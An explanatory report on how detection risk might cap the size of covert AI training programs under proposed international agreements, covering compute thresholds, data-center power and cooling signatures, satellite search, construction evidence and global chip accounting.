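# Detection risk as a limit on the size of covert AI training programs

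## What a covert training program is and why detection would keep it small

A covert training program trains AI in breach of an agreement or law and is hidden from the people who enforce it. Such programs are hypothetical, since no agreement to halt or cap the training of the most capable AI is in force as of December 2026. In September a slowdown was still a proposal, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) could assess only the commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made.

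A common objection to a halt on AI training is that somebody would cheat. A common reply is that a developer who wants to stay hidden has to stay small, and a small program should produce weaker AI than a large one. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, as much electricity as a town, somewhere to house the machines, and staff who know how to run them. A program that large would probably be noticed, though a small one might not be. The strength of this reply is a matter of degree, and the evidence is indirect. It comes from surveys of data centers, cases of chip smuggling, the history of secret weapons programs, and modeling.

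### Training, chips and units

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

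Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so developers use chips built for the purpose. One such chip, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for training. Because data centers contain many kinds of chip, analysts measure their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one H100.

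Chips also need power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt each. Ten megawatts is about what eight thousand American homes use on average. The conversion is rough because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a program that uses them draws less power than its H100e count suggests.

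### What a halt or cap would forbid

Most detailed proposals for limiting AI rely on controlling hardware, and several set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which an agreement would ban or monitor training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. The strictest threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. The other three proposals are the 2025 versions of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

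| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Chips needed to reach the ban in one year | Their power draw | Licenses or monitors training above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 60 H100e | 0.06 megawatts | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 600 H100e | 0.6 megawatts | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | about 60,000 H100e | 60 megawatts | 10^25 FLOP |
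| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 60,000 H100e | 60 megawatts | 10^25 FLOP |

The thresholds are those Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate. The chip counts and power figures follow from the conversions above if chips run at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues also assume when they estimate the cost of training.

Some of the proposals limit the speed of computing as well as the total amount. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 operations per second, the capacity of 10,000 H100e, and Aguirre would allow ten times that. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

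The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than some existing models took to train. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. The limit is this low because no one knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

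A lower limit can be broken by a smaller program, which is harder to detect. At the 2025 price, the sixty or so chips that could break the 10^24 limit within a year cost about $2 million, while the chips needed to break the 10^27 limit in the same time cost about $2 billion. A search for suspicious buildings is unlikely to find the cheaper program. The argument from size therefore supports only the more modest claim that a cheat could go somewhat beyond a strict limit without much risk, but could not go far beyond it.

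### The argument step by step

The reasoning has roots in nuclear arms control. Wasil and colleagues want verification methods that give early and reliable warning of a breach, a standard they trace to a 1946 American report on the international control of atomic energy. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals that governments could consider. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits these methods with helping to make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Yonadav Shavit applied the approach to AI in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed monitoring chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Much of the later literature builds on that idea.

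Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Highly capable AI takes a great deal of computing.
2. Computing on that scale leaves signatures, meaning observable traces such as heat, power draw, missing chips or recruited staff.
3. The signatures grow with the size of the program.
4. Discovery is costly for the developer.
5. A developer who wants to stay hidden therefore keeps the program below a certain size.
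6. A program of that size lags behind developers who obey the rules and have far more computing.

The dependence on computing is well supported for AI as developers build it now. Scher and colleagues note that work at the leading edge takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which in their view makes checking practical. Harack and colleagues add that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. But the amount of computing needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, so the first step of the argument has to state the date it applies to. The evidence to watch is the record of algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing yields).

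The evidence on a building's signatures comes from data center surveys and satellite images. For chips, it comes from production records and smuggling cases, and for staff, the best evidence is the history of secret weapons programs. All of these signatures plausibly grow with the size of the program, though not necessarily smoothly. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, judge that most unconcealed facilities of 10,000 H100e are detectable, but that the odds of detection fall sharply below that size.

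An obvious way around this step is to divide one program among many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training split between distant data centers will work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that inspectors must check small data centers too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that the available methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

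The cost of discovery has a simple formal statement. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, describes a cheat who will break the rules only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their idea to AI agreements. Write p for the chance of detection, C for the cost of getting caught and G for the expected gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

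p × C > G.

If a government would lose ten times as much by being caught as it hopes to gain, a detection chance of just over one in ten is enough to deter it. According to the post, inspectors have an advantage because a covert attacker loses everything at the first slip, while one who does not mind exposure can keep trying. Inspectors can therefore keep adding detection methods until the risk is no longer worth taking.

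The size limit follows from the same inequality. If p rises with the size of the program while C and G stay constant, there is a largest program whose risk the developer will accept. But G may rise too, because a bigger program promises better AI. A government that expected a very large program to give it a lasting advantage over every rival might accept a risk it would never take for a small one. In that case, the inequality could rule out medium-sized programs but still permit a very large one. Whether this happens depends mostly on C, which has been studied much less than p. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) does not cover enforcement. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted does address it, with responses that start with diplomacy and sanctions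 and could escalate to disrupting the work by other means. It is hard to predict whether governments would escalate that far.

The lag in the last step is the hardest to estimate. It depends on how much computing stays hidden and how quickly a small team can improve its methods, and the available estimates come from models with no real case to test them against. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that the group's members had different intuitions about covert programs while modeling them and remain substantially uncertain.

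### A full halt and a managed slowdown

Lagging here means being behind the legal frontier, the most capable AI that developers who obey the rules are allowed to have at a given time. How that frontier changes over time depends on the kind of agreement.

Scher and colleagues propose a full halt, which they expect might have to last for decades. Larsen lists a version of it as "Plan S", an indefinite halt on progress at the frontier. A covert program would start behind, but because legal AI would not be advancing, the program could catch up given enough years, even with modest resources. From then on it would have the most capable AI in the world, and keeping the program small would only delay that point. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger that a covert program succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building the technology themselves.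 Their draft agreement tries to slow covert progress by restricting computing and also research into better algorithms.

Under a managed slowdown, the legal frontier keeps rising at a pace that governments set. The fullest description is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, companies keep training in data centers open to inspectors from both countries, and the two governments jointly raise a ceiling on capability. The planners expect to locate about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves a cheater with very little computing power by comparison. A covert program has to advance faster than the legal frontier just to narrow the gap between them.

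That setting is easier for the enforcers in most respects. But in *AI 2040* all AI research becomes public so that every country can see what the others are doing, and a covert program could read the results too. It would still lack the chips to make full use of them. A halt that stopped research would deny it that help.

### States, companies and criminal groups

Who runs the program affects both the chance of detection and its consequences. Scher and colleagues single out countries that never join the agreement and members that cheat in secret. A country outside the agreement has made no promise and might train openly. If it does, the remedy is to keep chips from reaching it and to apply pressure. Detection is harder when a member state cheats, because it trains in secret.

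Such a state can run an illegal training job in a data center that inspectors already know about, or it can build one that they don't. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats detecting covert projects separately from checking declared chips, and the argument from size mainly concerns these hidden facilities. A government has unusual means of protecting one. It can close its airspace to surveillance flights, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and withhold electricity records that might reveal a large steady load. It can also turn inspectors away, although a refusal would arouse suspicion. That leaves methods that don't need the suspect's consent, of which Wasil and colleagues count five: satellite and other remote sensing, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

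A company that hides a program from its own government is much more exposed to detection than a state program is. The police can search its premises, the utility can hand over its power bills, and the law may protect an employee who reports the work. If the government knows about the program and keeps it secret, it is effectively a state program.

Criminal groups face the same police and have further handicaps. They would need chips that no legal seller would supply in quantity, and they would need to recruit from a small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. But the prospect of discovery may restrain criminal groups less than it would a government, because sanctions and disgrace mean little to people who are already outlaws. For now, the expense of training keeps most such groups out. Koopmanschap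 and Barten warn that if the computing needed for dangerous capabilities keeps falling, more actors will be able to break the rules, and each will need a smaller facility.

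## Power, cooling and construction: what each size of facility gives away

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and a building full of chips has to shed that heat as fast as the chips produce it. For this reason, BlueDot Impact's *Are you secretly training AI?*, a project from a 2024 course on AI governance, called power use and cooling equipment unavoidable signatures of large-scale training. The heat is unavoidable, but an outsider's ability to recognize it depends on the size of the facility and on how many ordinary buildings shed heat in the same way.

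### From chips to cooling equipment

An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts. The rest of the server hardware and the switches that connect the servers add substantially to that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 megawatts with this equipment included. The conversion that Koopmanschap and Barten use gives 100 megawatts.

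The kind of chip makes a bigger difference to power use. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that surveys the world's largest AI data centers, estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e and draws 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's entry *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts for a campus in Inner Mongolia, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A country that could not get the most efficient chips might therefore need two and a half times the power for the same computing, which would make its hidden facilities easier to find. Newer chips reduce the power needed and make such facilities harder to find.

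In a large data center, the heat usually leaves through equipment outside the walls. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water, and have a few very large fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans that blow air across coils of refrigerant. The bigger the equipment, the more heat it can carry away, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute measured that relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products. Its analysts can then work backward from a photograph to the power that the computers use:

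power used by computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. An image of one Google building in Omaha shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The method gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implies. The estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values based on other evidence, such as known numbers of chips.

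The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings have no obvious equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no visible fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Amazon did not adopt this design to deceive anyone, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

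### What satellites, aircraft and utility records show

Ordinary satellite photographs are the cheapest evidence and require no permission from the country being photographed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for in an image with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. A large data center has a broad, flat, often pale roof, with cooling equipment on it or beside the building. Backup generators stand in regular rows near the walls, and a substation brings in power from the grid. A warehouse can have the same roof, but it has trucks and loading areas around its edges. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller usually show up only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

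Seeing a data center's buildings and cooling units doesn't prove that its machines are running. Thermal images are better evidence. When the energy analytics company SynMax flew a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt building with a reported startup date of October 2025, the cooling units were all in place on the roof, but they were cold. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the building was not yet operating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests also looking for a steady temperature, since a working data center's chips run around the clock and may keep it within a narrow range all day. Sometimes an ordinary photograph is enough. In its *Satellite Explorer*, Epoch AI judged one building at the Huawei campus to be operating partly because moving fan blades had left colored streaks in the image.

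Satellites can also measure heat. HAQAST (2025), a NASA team that applies satellite data to air quality and health, has tried using free thermal images from Landsat 8 to observe a data center in Atlanta, but each pixel of that sensor covers about 100 meters. Commercial images are much sharper. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released one with a resolution of 3.5 meters that showed the cooling systems and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas.

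The Rockdale site mines bitcoin around the clock, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the consumption of the town's best-known mine at 700 megawatts. A heat image shows that a building is consuming a lot of power, but not whether the power is going to bitcoin mining, ordinary cloud computing or an illegal training run. If an agreement required owners to declare every large data center, inspectors could at least compare the image with the register.

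Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures, from the side as well as from above. Electricity records can also help identify a data center, because its load stays high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A state can deny outsiders both these pictures and the electricity records.

A developer could avoid the records by generating its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any scale. A 100-kilowatt generator would attract no notice, but a large facility's power plant could give it away. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis data center. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35, and after a public outcry the company began removing the extra ones. The photographs were taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was checking on a company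 that operated openly, but anyone looking for a covert program could also count turbines from the air.

### Four sizes of facility

The table shows how a facility of each size would look if its owner did not try to hide it. Most of the entries come from Koopmanschap and Barten, whose data center counts come from a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The 100-megawatt example comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and the costs are based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips.

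| | 100 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.1 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 10 megawatts | 100 to 150 megawatts |
| Cooling equipment | a few indoor units with outdoor condensers | air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | long rows of towers or chillers |
| Building | a 12-meter container | a small or mid-sized commercial building | about 2,000 square meters | a campus (a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, covers 100,000 square meters) |
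| Data centers of at least this power worldwide | 10,000 to 30,000 | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 335 to 1,325 | some fraction of the 335 to 1,325 |
| Other look-alikes | millions of American businesses | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | bitcoin mines, factories, large campuses | the largest bitcoin mines, smelters |
| Approximate cost | $4 million | $40 million | $400 million | $4 billion or more |

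From outside, the smallest of these facilities is practically indistinguishable from an ordinary commercial building. Its condensers look like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings, and it uses as much power as a business with a lot of refrigeration. Yet it has more than enough chips to break the strictest proposed ban within a year, so enforcing a limit that low would depend on tracking chips and on people disclosing the program.

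A facility ten times larger still looks ordinary, because a chiller on the roof of a mid-sized office is unremarkable. Central chillers are less common than packaged units, at 3% of American commercial buildings, but those buildings are large and contain 19% of the floor space.

At 10,000 H100e, a facility becomes large enough to justify tall, ground-mounted cooling towers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. These towers usually serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Because the chips take up little room, the facility would have a big building's cooling equipment on a plot about a third the size of a soccer field, and an analyst would notice the mismatch.

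The signature therefore grows in steps, with a large step where the kind of equipment changes. That threshold depends on which equipment is cheapest, not on a physical limit, so a developer who valued secrecy enough could pay more for something less conspicuous.

A facility of 100,000 H100e would be about average among the sites in Epoch AI's survey, which covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, or a mean of 157 megawatts each. Journalists photograph sites of this size, and neighbors complain about them.

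### The 10,000-chip figure and where it comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten rated each method of detection at each of the four sizes, first for a facility whose owner does nothing to hide it and then for one whose owner does. These are their ratings for the three physical methods:

| Method | Concealment | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | none | works | works | fails | fails |
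| Satellites | active | partly works | fails | fails | fails |
| Aircraft | none | works | works | partly works | fails |
| Aircraft | active | partly works | fails | fails | fails |
| Power records | none | works | partly works | partly works | fails |
| Power records | active | partly works | fails | fails | fails |

From these ratings, they judge that unconcealed facilities become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100e. They think nobody can rule out actively hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. Detection methods also work better together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power.

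The ratings are judgments without probabilities attached. "Partly works" could mean a one in ten chance of discovery each year or a one in two chance, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer deciding how much risk to take.

The 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection is based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts. It missed the only four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

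The evidence for a 10-megawatt threshold is thin. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range, and four misses are too few to support conclusions about small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but not that it is impossible below that. More effort might turn up smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that they don't publish. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that active concealment is understudied and remains very uncertain, so the lower half of their table deserves less confidence than the upper half.

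A more serious gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten give no false positive rate for Clymer's program, meaning the share of ordinary buildings it wrongly flags as data centers. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell whether inspectors could use the program to search a whole country. Suppose they run a program with a 100% true positive rate over a million buildings, one of which is a covert facility. If it wrongly flags one ordinary building in a hundred, they have 10,000 false leads to check. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, they have about a hundred, which a small team could check in a few weeks.

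The choice of comparison buildings also matters. A detection program may easily tell data centers from houses and shops but do badly with bitcoin mines and cold stores, the buildings inspectors would most need it to exclude. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and suggests that cooling equipment may be the best way to tell them apart.

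### How a real search works

Epoch AI's survey is the best public test of how easily outsiders can find data centers. The search usually begins with a written source, such as a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database. Satellite images then help locate the site. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings they recognized as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find a data center by accident while looking for another one nearby.

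Much of the detail about a data center comes from permits. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, their capacity, the address and the owner. Companies also volunteer information. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on an estimate of 147.

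In November 2025 the survey covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same figure. By December 3, 2026 coverage had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The institute has never tried to find everything, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. It gives priority to the largest sites, began mostly with the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The threefold rise in about a year suggests that much of the shortfall came from limited effort.

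Even so, the survey suggests that smaller facilities are hard to find. Epoch AI says that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story or database. Clymer's classifier recognized data centers of around 10 megawatts, but recognizing a data center in an image is much easier than knowing which places to photograph. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers without prior leads, partly because new images are harder to get than old ones.

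Cost is another obstacle for private researchers. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost about $140 million, and images sharp enough to show cooling fans would cost far more. A government with its own reconnaissance satellites doesn't pay those prices, and it may have informants and intercepted messages to narrow the search.

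A covert program would also issue no press releases and file no honest permits, which would deprive searchers of most of their leads. Epoch AI's results are therefore a poor guide to how well an outside group could find undeclared sites. Governments could presumably do better than any outside group, but it is unclear how much better. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI computing that do not depend on other countries' cooperation. This suggests it does not think the agencies already have good ones.

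### Construction

A data center changes the landscape while it is being built but changes little from month to month once it is operating. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of construction as clearing the site, planning the halls, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, adding the roof and walls, installing the cooling equipment and substations, and finally testing. Most projects take 18 to 30 months from first concept to operation, which gives satellites many chances to photograph them. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten-meter resolution, can show land clearing and new buildings.

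The Federation's study of the data center in Ajman shows how much these images can reveal. Khazna, the builder, announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also help analysts estimate how many rows of computers a hall will hold.

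Ajman was an easy case because the company had announced what it was building. An image of the site from May 2024, before the announcement, showed two fenced yards, some storage units and a housing development next door, but nothing that pointed to a data center. Builders install the most distinctive equipment near the end of construction. Until then, the site looks much like one of the warehouses that most countries are always building.

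Substations and power lines can provide an earlier clue to size. At xAI's first Memphis site, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one new substation. Satellite images showed a third substation of about the same size, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply roughly 150 megawatts. The utility's statements supported this estimate.

Construction also adds to the risk of detection, because any of the workers could tell someone what they had built. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a figure of about five person-years of skilled labor per megawatt of data center and six per megawatt of new power generation. At those rates, a 100-megawatt facility would take about 500 person-years to build, plus another 600 if it had its own power plant. A 10-megawatt facility would take about 50, and a 1-megawatt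 facility only about five, equivalent to a handful of electricians and fitters working for a year.

If a tip leads inspectors to a suspicious building, they can look back through years of archived images to see its construction. This matters most for facilities that a government builds shortly before signing an agreement, when nobody is yet looking for violations. The images help less if the government puts the computers in an existing building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings or city centers and lack the clear visual signs of a large campus.

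### Underground and industrial sites

Putting a facility underground hides the building, but the facility must still release heat, and the digging itself can be detected. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments already use several methods to detect underground construction. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from underground cooling machinery, but they have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Teague and colleagues judged that seabed data centers are an unlikely option compared with data centers underground or disguised as industrial facilities, and that satellite images would be most useful for detecting seabed sites during construction and maintenance.

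A developer could hide a data center inside an industrial site, which is a strong objection to the whole argument from physical signatures. A smelter or chemical plant already has a substation, cooling equipment, a fence and a large load that runs day and night. A big aluminum smelter draws several hundred megawatts, so an extra 10 megawatts would add only a few percent and could pass for a normal change in output. The owner might also avoid visible construction by using existing buildings. A facility of 100,000 H100e would be harder to hide this way, because its 100 to 150 megawatts would be a substantial share of even a very large plant's consumption. Industrial cover therefore probably raises the size of facility that a developer can hide, but larger facilities are still harder to hide than smaller ones.

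Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can visit such sites. Their draft agreement provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to places where inspectors suspect a violation. Baker and colleagues similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that satellite, aerial and infrared images are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. The images only have to identify candidate sites, and a visit settles each case. Inspectors would have little trouble recognizing thousands of AI chips in racks, even at a chemical plant whose cooling towers look ambiguous from orbit.

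Inspection works well as long as the list of sites to check is short enough. Above 10 megawatts there are perhaps a thousand data centers in the world. Bitcoin mines add more, including 137 in the United States alone by one official count, and heavy industry probably adds many thousands. No inspectorate could visit them all often, but it could start with sites whose power use is hard to explain, such as a smelter that uses more power than before but produces no more metal. At 1 megawatt, the list would also include ordinary hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and random visits would have little chance of finding anything.

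Even a government with no covert program might turn inspectors away, because many large industrial sites hold commercial secrets and some are used for military work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes out of their analysis, but warn that these disputes may limit verification before the technology does.

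## Chips: counting what was made and finding what is missing

A one-megawatt facility can pass for a supermarket, but it still needs about a thousand H100e of chips, and nearly all such chips come from a handful of factories. Inspectors can therefore start from the factories instead of the buildings. They count the chips made, check where each one is, and investigate any that are unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on this approach. It suggests that searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered, but that this would be less dependable than tracking the chips.

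### The balance

The accounting is a subtraction:

largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips located − chips scrapped

A chip counts as located once inspectors have confirmed that it is where its owner declared. The number of chips not located is an upper limit on the number in covert programs, since some of the missing chips will have burned out or be sitting in a warehouse, and many owners may hold the rest. The limit applies to the whole world. A developer who splits a program among fifty small buildings makes the buildings harder to find but still needs the same number of chips, so the same number go missing from the count.

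The limit holds only if each figure is right. If a factory hides some of its output, the production figure will be too low. If an owner reports working chips as scrapped and then sells them, the scrap figure will be too high. Inspectors would therefore need to see the dead chips or watch their destruction before subtracting them.

Locating chips takes less work than one might expect. In the simplest scheme that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, owners register their chips, inspectors visit and check a random sample, and cameras then watch for removals. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

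1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one chip in a hundred is missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. That chance is nearly the same whether the building is supposed to hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. Governments could begin these inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Chips that securely report their own location would need at least two years of development.

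### Why production is the easiest term to know

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an AI chip passes through very few companies before it goes on sale. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips.

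Inspectors at these plants could get several counts of the same chips. Each chip model needs a known amount of memory, so if a factory reported too few processors, the memory makers' records would show more memory parts than the reported processors could use.

Outside researchers already make rough counts of AI chips without inspecting factories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the output of the largest chip designers from company revenue, average prices and press reports. For most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because it discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon's own chips.

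The database leaves out smaller designers and chips made for gaming computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to add up every chip available to Chinese companies, includes figures for nine Chinese designers other than Huawei. Their chips come to about 200,000 H100e, which is only 1% of the world total but would fill two facilities of the largest size in the previous section's table.

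### The balance at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten did the subtraction using Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips. They write of 20.2 million chips, but *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis that uses the same total, shows that the figure is in H100 equivalents (H100e). A missing million H100e could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or more than three million of its older A100s.

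| Owner | Computing capacity bought by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million H100e |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 million H100e |
| xAI | 0.55 million H100e |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.12 million H100e |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million H100e |
| Total | 20.2 million H100e |

The first three rows add up to the 15.7 million H100e that Epoch AI traced to particular companies. The top row follows from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, which gives those five companies 71% of the total. Most of the remaining H100e, about 4.5 million, probably belongs to ordinary businesses that researchers have not yet examined individually. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-sponsored projects, firms that run their own AI, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000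 H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more effort would account for much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million H100e unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They reached the million by judgment rather than calculation. Even if it is right, it is a very loose limit. A million H100e would fill ten facilities of 100,000 H100e each. Running at half speed for a year, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, sixteen times the threshold of the loosest ban among the proposals compared earlier. Current public chip accounting would therefore not force a covert program to be small.

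The figure may also not be a true upper bound, because tracing a chip to an owner tells us much less than locating it. Epoch AI estimated Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue from analysts' reports and converted that share into chips, rather than counting the chips in Microsoft's buildings. It does not track which country the chips are in. At the end of March 2026, its survey of data centers had located only 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100e. Under an agreement, the big companies would have to declare the rest and inspectors could check, but neither has happened yet.

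The remainder is also small compared with the possible errors in the numbers it comes from. A 5% error in the total would be as large as the unexplained million H100e. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its "other" category by around a million H100e. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips.

Scrapping adds a similar amount of doubt. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable because recent sales are much larger than old ones. But Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists quarterly sales that total about 1.6 million H100e before 2024. If owners said that most of those chips had worn out and inspectors could not check, the claim could account for the whole unexplained million.

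Finally, many chips are in transit or in storage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were running. The other four million or so were with server assemblers, on their way to customers, or waiting for a building with power. Nvidia held another $21 billion of inventory that the ownership figures leave out.

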